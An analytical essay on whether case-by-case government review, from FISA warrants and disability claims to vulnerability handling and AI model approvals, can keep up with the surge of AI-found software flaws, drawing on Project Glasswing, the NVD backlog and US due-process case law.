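# Can case-by-case government review survive machine-scale volumes of AI-generated findings?

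## What case-by-case review is and when it becomes a rubber stamp

In case-by-case review, an official decides each matter on its own facts. Lawyers call such a decision an individual determination. Governments make these decisions about pensions, visas, search warrants and new medicines. When one agency makes thousands or millions of them a year, the process is usually called mass adjudication.

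An ordinary example is a disability claim to the US Social Security Administration by a person who can no longer work. An examiner collects her medical records, sometimes sends her for another medical examination, and then works through a fixed series of questions: whether she is working now, how severe her condition is, whether she could still do her old job, and whether she could do some other one. A 58-year-old who has only ever laid bricks can be approved while a 35-year-old bookkeeper with the same diagnosis is refused. If the examiner refuses the claim, the agency has to give its reasons. The claimant can then ask the agency to reconsider, request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and eventually seek review by a federal court.

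In an equities review, a government decides what to do with a software flaw it has learned of, typically a zero-day vulnerability, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Officials can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or keep it secret so that spies, soldiers or police can use it to get into a target's devices. Keeping it secret leaves every other user open to anyone else who finds the same flaw. The American version is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

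In a model approval, government officials examine what an AI model can do before its release and decide whether they object to the release or want conditions on it. The examination may bind the developer or be voluntary.

Governments designed both kinds of review for small numbers of cases. AI systems now produce findings far faster than these reviews were designed to handle. A finding is a claim that an official body has to act on, such as a reported flaw or a worrying test result.

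Benefits claims have a check on mistakes that equities reviews and model approvals mostly lack. A disability claimant knows that her case exists, has the strongest reason to notice a mistake in it, and can challenge it. No one is in that position in an equities review. The people left exposed when the government keeps a flaw undisclosed never learn that a decision was made, the file is secret, and courts seldom look at it. In a model approval, the developer has lawyers, but it will complain about a refusal or a delay, not about an approval that was too lenient.

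Errors also differ in how many people they harm. A wrong disability decision is grave for one household, so an agency that gets 95% of claims right has done roughly 95% of its job. One flaw kept secret too long in a common operating system, or one dangerous model, can harm millions of people. A body that gets 95% of those cases right may still have failed at most of its job if the most harmful cases are among the other 5%.

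### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A review is a rubber stamp when its outcome no longer depends on the facts of the case. The reviewer would sign even a much weaker file. Researchers can test this by swapping files in an experiment but hardly ever on a real docket, so outsiders have to rely on what they can observe.

A review process can keep its formal procedures even after it stops considering most cases individually. *The New Due Process*, by Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, describes American state courts that process debt, eviction and child-support cases in bulk. These courts still provide notice, a hearing, the chance to present evidence and the possibility of an appeal. But only a small fraction of cases still get individual consideration, mostly because the defendants have no lawyer and cannot use these procedures.

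Five other observations are more useful:

- How long the reviewer spends on a case, compared with how long and how difficult the file is.
- Whether outcomes follow the facts. Strong files should succeed more often than weak ones, and it should not matter much which reviewer happens to get the case.
- Whether the written reasons fit this case only, or would serve equally well for the next fifty.
- How often the reviewer says no, or changes something.
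- How often decisions prove wrong when somebody re-examines them. A sampling audit does this for a random selection, in order to estimate the error rate of the whole set.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzes more than 33,000 search warrant applications that Utah police submitted over three years. They applied through an electronic system that records when a judge opens and signs each application. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission and eventually approved 98%.

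A practised judge may need no more than three minutes to review a short, routine affidavit. But the researchers had the full text of the affidavits, and after accounting for length and complexity, they concluded that judges had approved many warrants without reading them carefully or in full. They then read a random subsample and found cases in which review had clearly failed. Electronic filing probably does not explain the speed, since de Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings in which the median was two minutes and twelve seconds.

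### Why a high approval rate proves little

Critics of a review body usually cite its approval rate first. The longest argument over what such a rate means concerns the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges that rules on government requests to wiretap or search suspected foreign agents. The court is also the closest well-documented parallel to an equities review, because it works in secret and normally hears only from the government.

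According to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, agencies made 33,900 requests to the court between 1979 and 2012 and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Many people concluded that the court was a rubber stamp. The legal scholar Theodore Ruger called the government's success rate "unparalleled in any other American court", and Laura Donohue of Georgetown University told a Senate committee that it raised a serious question about whether the court was doing what Congress had set it up to do.

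Clarke thinks the statistic is nearly worthless because an agency has no reason to file a request that will lose. Each application takes time and puts the agency's reputation at stake. The agency has filed tens of thousands of them and knows what the judges want, and the court signals how it is likely to rule before the final filing.

Suppose an agency would like to wiretap 100 people. A strict court would allow 60 of the requests, so the agency files only those 60 and wins them all. A court that reads nothing would allow all 100, so the agency files 100 and wins them all. The approval rate is 100% in both cases, but the requests differ in number and quality, which outsiders cannot see.

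Ruger's claim was wrong on the numbers. Clarke counts 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, of which courts approved 99.93%. But this comparison supports the surveillance court less than it seems to. It shows that near-total approval is normal when only one side appears. The Utah judges also approved 98%, and many of them do not seem to have read what they were approving. Clarke concedes that the ordinary wiretap hearings could be rubber stamps too.

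FISA court judges defend themselves by arguing that most of their influence comes before the ruling. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the process in letters to the Senate. The government submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A staff attorney at the court telephones the government with questions and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses. The judge reads both and forms a preliminary view, which the attorney passes on to the government. The government can then add facts, accept conditions, ask for a hearing or give up. The court began tracking changes in the summer of 2013, and over three months 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of its questions or actions. Walton admitted that deciding which changes were substantive, and whether the court alone had caused them, could be a judgment call. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber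 stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reported that a former chief judge made the same case in March 2026, saying the court often pushes back and makes agencies modify their requests.

Better figures now exist, because Congress requires the courts to count drafts as well as final filings. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them. Of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, it granted 157 (61%) without change, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court's approval rate therefore depends on whether drafts are counted.

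The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles the second count, treats a draft as denied if the government dropped it after hearing that the court would not grant it. The count leaves out cases in which the court's questions led the government to add facts but the proposed order stayed the same, so it misses some of the court's influence. On the other hand, a "modified" order may only run for a shorter time or carry a new reporting duty. In 2025, the court denied 18 requests in whole or in part, about 7%. The share that it modified or denied rose from roughly 26% in 2024, for the same kinds of application, to 39% in 2025. The rise could mean that the judges became stricter or that the drafts became worse.

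The court does sometimes refuse a request outright and explain why in a published opinion. In a January 2025 opinion released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court, after appointing an outside adviser, refused for lack of probable cause to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The count of 250 approvals out of 250 doesn't include that refusal, either because the application dated from the year before or because the government never filed a final version in 2025.

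Walton wrote that the court's lawyers might meet the government's as often as two or three times a week, and Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that this could also suggest a court working too closely with the people it supervises. The modification figures partly address this concern, but they only concern what the applications say. The facts in those applications come from the FBI, and the court relies on the government's word that they are sound.

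Since 2001 FBI agents have had to keep a file that documents every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor has had to certify it. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications that the court had approved. The FBI could not find the original file for four of them, and all of the other 25 applications contained apparent errors or facts without adequate support. The department then reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court and judged four of the errors material. How serious the findings are depends heavily on that judgment, which was made by the department that had filed the applications and not by the inspector general. The findings reflect worse on the supervisors than on the judges, because the supervisors had certified files that generally held no evidence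 that anyone had checked them thoroughly.

On this evidence the surveillance court is not a rubber stamp, at least not in the crude sense, because it changes or refuses too much of what it reviews. But the court reviews last, and an earlier signature may well have been a rubber stamp. A judge's close reading does little to correct a false statement that the supervisor let through.

Clarke's argument also implies that a review body with a growing caseload can't rely on its approval rate to detect declining scrutiny. If a careful reviewer slowly stops reading, agencies will learn to send weaker requests, and those will be approved too, so the rate can stay near 100% throughout.

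### Four responses to volume

The surveillance court's close attention goes to about five proposed applications a week. Utah's judges had more than 200 warrant applications a week between them, fitted around their other work. The two settings differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the arithmetic of workload is the same everywhere. Suppose a body receives *N* cases a year, gives a share *s* of them to an official, and spends *t* hours on each of those. With *R* reviewers who each work *h* hours a year,

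*s* × *N* × *t* = *R* × *h*.

If *N* rises a hundredfold, the rest of the equation has to make up a factor of a hundred. There are four ways to do it, and real agencies mix them:

- Hire more reviewers. This keeps the time per case intact, but it needs a hundred times as many qualified people, with security clearances where the work is secret, and they have to decide similar cases alike.
- Spend less time on each case. Utah's median of three minutes would become 1.8 seconds.
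- Sort the cases, or triage them, so that officials look closely at the urgent or risky ones and a machine or a clerk disposes of the rest. The facts of a case then matter only as far as the sorting picks them up.
- Stop deciding singly. A general rule settles a whole class of cases at once, and a programme approval covers a procedure or a range of future actions. Audits afterwards check how the rule or the programme is working.

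The surveillance court already uses the fourth. Under Section 702 of the surveillance statute, it reviews the government's procedures for choosing foreign targets abroad, normally once a year, and the agencies then pick the targets themselves. In 2025, the court's individual orders covered 606 targets and the Section 702 programme covered 349,823, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Volume explains only part of the difference, because American law also gives foreigners abroad less protection. Still, analysts must write down a factual basis for each target, Justice Department lawyers review the National Security Agency's choices afterwards, and the court hears of every violation they identify. The court can also refuse a programme, as it did in February 2025 with a new one aimed at drug trafficking, though it approved that programme in April. However, an approved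 programme can be hard to stop. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection can continue under the existing court orders until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

The case for this approach goes back to 1974, when the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that fairness in welfare claims depended on managing the accuracy of the whole system as well as on each claimant's hearing. Marcus and colleagues want courts to adopt the idea now. Auditing scales well because its precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the caseload, so 400 random decisions measure an error rate about as well in a million cases as in ten thousand. But a sample that size is very unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic errors. If ten decisions in a million are catastrophic, a random sample of 400 has about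 a 0.4% chance of including any of them.

The question is which of the four responses, or which combination, keeps outcomes based on the facts when the number of cases rises a hundredfold, and whether it does so in the few cases that account for most of the harm as well as in the average case.

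## Where AI-found software flaws pile up

AI has already multiplied the number of software flaws that somebody has to judge. A publicly known flaw usually gets a number in an international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, gathered every entry from January 2024 to October 2026 and found that the catalogue grew by about 3,800 flaws a month up to March 2026 and about 10,500 a month after that. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

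AI probably doesn't account for all of this. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, as one speaker noted at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue. A threefold rise is also much smaller than a hundredfold one. But a flaw enters the catalogue only at the end of a long process, and most of the flaws AI systems have found have not reached that point.

### Project Glasswing

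On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic judged that such models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), offered the model for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times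 without catching it.

Six weeks later Anthropic published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that progress in software security was now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

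Anthropic has since widened access, adding about 150 organisations in June. In October it moved the members into a larger programme that qualifying security professionals can apply to join.

### From discovery to a public record

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a certificate and put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw, and it has a CVE number. Most findings have not reached that stage. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of findings in the open-source software it scans, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

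| Step | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude lists a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledge the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a patch | 629 |

Findings pile up first at validation, where six outside security firms reproduce the flaws, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, and about 28,000 candidates have had neither a review nor a report. Anthropic has got past this bottleneck mainly by skipping the outside review. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

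The firms confirm 94% of what they review, so the queue probably consists mostly of real bugs. But the 94% includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, cites curl, a widely used data-transfer tool in which Mythos Preview reported five flaws. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show how much the results can depend on who judges them.

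Severity ratings are less reliable than the findings. In May, outside reviewers agreed with only 62% of the high or critical ratings they checked. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. The maintainers rated 51.3% of these flaws high or critical. Claude rated 91.5% that high, so its ratings are not much help in deciding which flaws to handle first.

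Duplicates are the next problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says some totals fell in November because many reported findings duplicated other findings by Anthropic. Delay makes duplication worse. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and at the CVE forum a Broadcom employee described organisations receiving outside reports of flaws they had found themselves months earlier.

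Notification is also limited by how many reports the recipients can handle. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

Repair is the biggest bottleneck. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Over the next 23 weeks, the totals grew by about 150 reports and 23 patches a week, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these flaws were reported recently, and maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public. Anthropic also misses some unannounced patches. Still, even if all 629 patches recorded by the end of that period had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have remained open after more than five months, minus any that Anthropic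 has since withdrawn.

Invented flaws can get through the last step, public cataloguing, as easily as real ones. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single online repository and found that AI had made up 54 of them. Those 54 still reached the US government's official database, and one entry carried the maximum severity score of 10. The process was a rubber stamp for them, since publication did not depend on whether the flaw existed.

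False and true reports create work at different steps. A false report wastes the time of whoever checks it, and checking has become harder. Participants at the CVE forum said that obviously bad AI reports were disappearing and that false ones now often looked professional. They named triage as the main bottleneck and described backlogs and burnout, although people who sign up for a forum on AI-found flaws are more likely than most to have trouble with them. A true report passes the check and then takes up the time of whoever writes the patch. Better filtering therefore moves part of the backlog from validation to repair.

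### Vendors that kept up

If volume overwhelmed every reviewer, the companies in Project Glasswing should have slowed down. Mosk tested this by comparing 13 of them, the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic itself) and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could have joined. The comparison covers the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and rests on the equation

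log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × (Glasswing firm with access),

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the month effect removes whatever changed for everyone at once. What remains, *β*, is the extra growth at the Glasswing firms. Mosk estimated it at 0.784, which means that their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or some 36 more a month for each firm.

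High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not limited to minor flaws. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, did not change the estimate, but they contributed only ten flaws. Repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier showed no effect. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, however, the rise was only about 40% and statistically borderline. That comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic widened access and the largest increases occurred.

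Mosk then looked for a slowdown in repair and found none. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' discoveries on to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing vendors took no longer to ship fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that maintain versions of Linux, who had no access to the model, still shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day.

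This is evidence that a reviewer can absorb a doubled caseload. But both measures cover only flaws that were eventually fixed and disclosed, so a report stuck in a vendor's queue does not count against the vendor, as Mosk acknowledges. The measures may therefore miss a backlog. The extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month across all 13 firms, while Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, most of them still undisclosed.

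Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers exploit two either way, the share halves even though attacks have not fallen. So publishing more flaws does not seem to have helped attackers, but it is less clear whether it hindered them. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

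Some of the load may have moved to other companies. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Those companies may not have had a frontier model or a large security team to deal with the flaws.

A public body would probably cope less well than Microsoft or Apple. A vendor owns the code, so its engineers can fix a doubtful flaw instead of arguing about it. It can also move staff to the problem and decide when to disclose what its own teams find. Anthropic reported in its May update that business customers had used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Engineers can usually test whether a patch works,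 whereas officials in an equities review have no comparable test for their decisions.

### The National Vulnerability Database stops analysing everything

The public body most exposed to the surge in reported flaws is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database. The database copies in each new CVE entry automatically, usually within an hour. Analysts then add the information users need to act on it, mainly a severity score and a machine-readable list of the affected products. Security software uses this list to check whether an organisation's systems have the flaw. Until 2026, NIST aimed to add this information to every entry.

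The backlog began with an administrative failure. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces it to February 2024, when NIST let its contract for analysts lapse. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had also stopped paying about half of the database's budget. NIST did not have a fully trained team again until November. It had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

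Submissions then grew too fast for NIST to catch up. They rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and were nearly a third higher still in early 2026. NIST fell behind in 2025 even though it analysed almost 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in its vulnerability database. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software the government has designated as critical. Every other entry still appears in the database, but with the label "lowest priority" and no date for analysis. NIST also set aside the backlog from before March 2026, and it no longer routinely writes its own severity score when the organisation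 that submitted the flaw has supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of an entry, and NIST will review the request as resources allow.

*Two Months In* (2026) found that of the 13,441 new entries that appeared in the first two months, NIST left at least 5,099 (38%) unscheduled. If that share has held at the more recent rate of 10,500 entries a month, the priority classes alone now bring in about 6,500 a month, more than NIST has ever processed in a month. Triage may only have delayed the point at which NIST falls behind.

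Federal agencies are well covered, but users of software outside the three classes bear the risk. A small manufacturer that runs such specialised software has to analyse the flaws itself, buy commercial data or go without. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. An email request helps only users who already suspect that an entry matters, and without the product list their security software may never alert them to it. The first criterion also covers a flaw only after attackers have exploited it.

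Under the old system, NIST did not always analyse even the top class of flaws promptly. The inspector general examined 226 exploited flaws and found that NIST had taken more than one weekday to analyse 34% of them. Civilian federal agencies have only two weeks to fix such flaws.

Dropping the duplicate severity scores probably does less harm than it seems to. The inspector general had pairs of specialists score 69 flaws, and the two ratings were identical for eight of them (12%). The test was strict, since a match required agreement on every component of the score. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and have their scores double-checked. But if scores depend so heavily on who assigns them, a second score adds little.

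In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database, with replies due by 13 October. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), it asked, among other things, whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still adequate when AI does much of the work. One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, argues that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws and proposes four structural changes to rebuild the system around the CVE catalogue.

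NIST is building a system of AI agents to help analyse entries, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). This could greatly increase how much NIST can process, especially for the product lists, which take up most of the analysts' time. It is less promising for scoring severity, because when the inspector general also tried an AI model on the scoring test, the results were about as inconsistent as the specialists'.

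### Gold Eagle

The federal government's other response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July under a June 2026 executive order that also deals with AI models. The Treasury leads it with CISA and the Department of War. The White House promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" and to cut duplicate scanning. It said intake had already begun but gave no figures for how many reports Gold Eagle had received or resolved.

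Reports come in through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software there will sort and rank them, and analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center will then decide which ones to take up with the makers of the affected software. A month after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center did not have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months for human review, and automatic intake would only move the queue to that stage.

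Researchers and vendors may also not trust the clearinghouse enough to take part. Participation is voluntary, and they have worked with the center for decades but have no such history with the Treasury. Moussouris also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target, because a spy agency that broke in would get them all at once. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the company Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse because he thought the private sector was already doing the job and Congress had given the government's part to CISA.

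The case for Gold Eagle is that a central body can merge several researchers' reports of the same flaw before they reach an exhausted maintainer. The government also knows more than any vendor about what foreign hackers are after, which could help maintainers decide what to patch first. Moussouris herself said that a clearinghouse that validated reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well. Dan Lorenc, who heads the security company Chainguard, thought the worry about validation was a bit outdated because companies had got much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He thought it would be more useful to tell people what to do about a flaw.

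These benefits are plausible but depend on staff and participation, and the government has published little about either. Moussouris urged the government to set a baseline at the start, because without one nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped.

### One decision for many flaws

People can avoid some of the work by not deciding about each flaw separately. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Users only had to install one update to get the fixes, although Mozilla's engineers still had to deal with all 271 flaws.

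The bank Capital One applies a similar idea internally. Its representative told the CVE forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether attackers could exploit a flaw than it would take to fix it, and recommended fixing it and moving on. AI writes many of the patches, and about 80% of those pass human review without changes. In effect, the bank follows a general rule instead of judging each flaw, but still reviews each patch.

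How the catalogue counts flaws is also a matter of convention. One Claude finding in wolfSSL has two CVE numbers, and at least 399 of the 629 patched findings have none.

Bulk fixing works best where updates are easy and frequent. The operator of a power plant may be unable to patch a custom-built control system, and then has to protect against each serious flaw in some other way. Bulk fixing also assumes that the right decision is nearly always the same. That is true for a company with flaws in its own software, because it almost always wants them removed.

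## When the law lets a general rule replace individual decisions

A government agency that stops deciding cases one at a time may have to defend the change in court, unlike a company that decides to fix every flaw in its own software. In the United States, the main limit comes from the due process clauses of the Constitution, which bar the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. Courts have long debated when fair procedure requires a separate decision on each person's facts. Their answer depends less on the number of cases than on the kind of question the agency has to settle.

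### Two tax disputes in Denver

Around 1900, Denver paved a street and planned to charge the owners of the lots along it according to how much each lot had benefited. The city promised in a published notice that its council would hear written complaints. The owners filed a long complaint objecting, among other things, that individual lots had not benefited as much as the city planned to charge for them. The council then met without telling the owners, recorded that nobody had complained about how it divided the cost, and confirmed every charge. Because the complaint on file contradicted that record, the council's approval looks like an early rubber stamp.

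In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), Justice William Moody ruled for the owners. Besides accepting written complaints, the city had to let the owners support them by argument, "however brief", and if necessary by evidence, "however informal".

Seven years later the Supreme Court decided *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*. Colorado's tax boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without hearing any of the owners, and one of them sued. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote the opinion rejecting the claim. When a rule covers more than a few people, he argued, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it, and they are protected by their political power over the people who make it. He admitted the increase could be unjust to an owner whose property the city already valued at its full worth.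 But that owner had already had a chance to appeal the individual valuation, so the general rule rested on earlier individual decisions.

Holmes distinguished the two cases by the number of people affected and by the grounds on which the tax affected them. Number alone would be a dangerous test, because an agency could drop hearings as soon as it had enough cases. Later lawyers put more weight on the grounds. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis called facts about a particular party "adjudicative" and facts about the world "legislative". Whether one lot gained from the paving is an adjudicative fact, and whether assessors undervalue property throughout Denver is a legislative one. Deciding a million disability claims still requires facts about each claimant, so on this reading volume alone does not entitle a government to stop deciding cases individually.

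### How much procedure one person gets

When someone is entitled to an individual determination, the procedure can range from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required the latter before officials could stop welfare payments. Recipients had to receive notice with reasons, and they could bring a lawyer, present evidence orally and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide solely on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. The Court required this because a family that wrongly lost its welfare payments might have nothing to live on while it appealed.

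Six years later the Court retreated. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. It stopped his benefits anyway. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he sued to get one first.

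He lost. The Court's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), tells judges to weigh three things:

- The private interest at stake. Eldridge would get back pay if he eventually won, so what he stood to lose was his income in the meantime. The wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year. The Court still thought disabled workers usually needed the money less than welfare recipients did, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty and other aid was available.
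- The risk of error, and how much more procedure would reduce it. The Court thought a hearing would add little, because these decisions mostly rest on doctors' written reports. Eldridge could also see his file and answer in writing.
- The government's burden. This included the cost of the hearings and of paying ineligible people until they had one. The Court warned that this money might ultimately come from people who deserved benefits.

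Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. The evidence on errors was also less reassuring than the outcome suggests. The parties' figures for how often reviewers reversed decisions ranged from 58.6% of those appealed at one stage to 3.3% of all decisions. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

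A simplified version of the test compares the harm a safeguard prevents with its cost. If a hearing lowers the chance of a mistake by *r*, a mistake does harm *L*, and a hearing costs *c*, the hearing is worth holding when

*r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose hearings would cut wrongful terminations from 5% to 3% of cases, each wrongful termination does $10,000 of harm, and a hearing costs $500. A hearing then prevents $200 of harm on average, which is less than it costs, so it fails the test. The result is the same for a thousand cases as for a million, because the total cost and the total harm prevented both grow in proportion to the number of cases. Volume matters only if it raises the cost of each hearing, for instance because qualified reviewers are scarce or because every hearing delays someone else's.

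Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the decision that this approach leaves out much of what people value in a hearing, such as being treated with dignity. For reviews of software flaws or AI models, the bigger problem is the Court's position that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedure. That standard suits benefits claims, but it could justify far too little procedure where a few mistakes do most of the harm, unless judges include the size of those rare harms in *L*.

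### Settling part of a decision once

An agency can also settle only one part of a decision by rule. Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back, applied for disability benefits in 1979. An agency judge found that she could no longer do her old job but could still do light work. He also had to decide whether suitable jobs existed in the national economy. Before 1978, vocational experts usually testified about that at hearings, and critics complained that they treated similar claimants differently.

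The agency had replaced that testimony with a published grid that showed whether enough jobs existed for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience. The grid showed enough jobs for someone like Campbell, so the agency denied her benefits.

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the grid. The agency still had to use the evidence from her hearing to determine what Campbell could do. But the number and types of jobs in the country were the same for every claimant, so a rule could establish them as fairly as an expert could at each hearing. Claimants could also argue that the grid did not fit them, and judges were not supposed to apply its age brackets mechanically in borderline cases.

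The gain in consistency was real, and efficiency mattered to an agency that received about 2.3 million disability claims in 1981. But splitting decisions this way can save only so much time. If a share *g* of the work on each case concerns questions common to many cases, settling those questions once raises capacity by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *g*).

If half the work is common to all cases and a rule settles it once, the same staff can handle twice as many cases. To handle a hundred times as many, 99% of the work would have to be common. A rule can also go out of date, and then the same mistake affects everyone it covers, so the agency has to recheck the general facts behind the rule as well as the facts of individual cases.

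### The one who decides must hear

When the law does require an individual determination, the *Morgan* cases of 1936 to 1941 concern what the person making it has to do. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards, and the dealers complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Supreme Court agreed in 1936 that such an order would be invalid: "the one who decides must hear." By "hear," the Court meant that the person who decided had to consider the evidence, though an examiner could take it and subordinates could sift it.

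When the case came back, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time to get its drift, and had taken the dealers' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read. In 1938 the Court struck down his order because the dealers had never had a proper chance to learn and answer the government's case. It declined to judge how thoroughly he had read the evidence. In 1941 it said that he should never have been questioned about his review of the record, any more than a judge would be.

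Courts have since allowed such questioning mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. This limit is sensible, because if every losing party could cross-examine the official who decided the case, agencies would have little time to decide anything, and officials might stop discussing their doubts candidly. But it also means that outsiders can seldom enforce the 1936 rule, because they usually cannot prove that an official broke it by signing a file unread.

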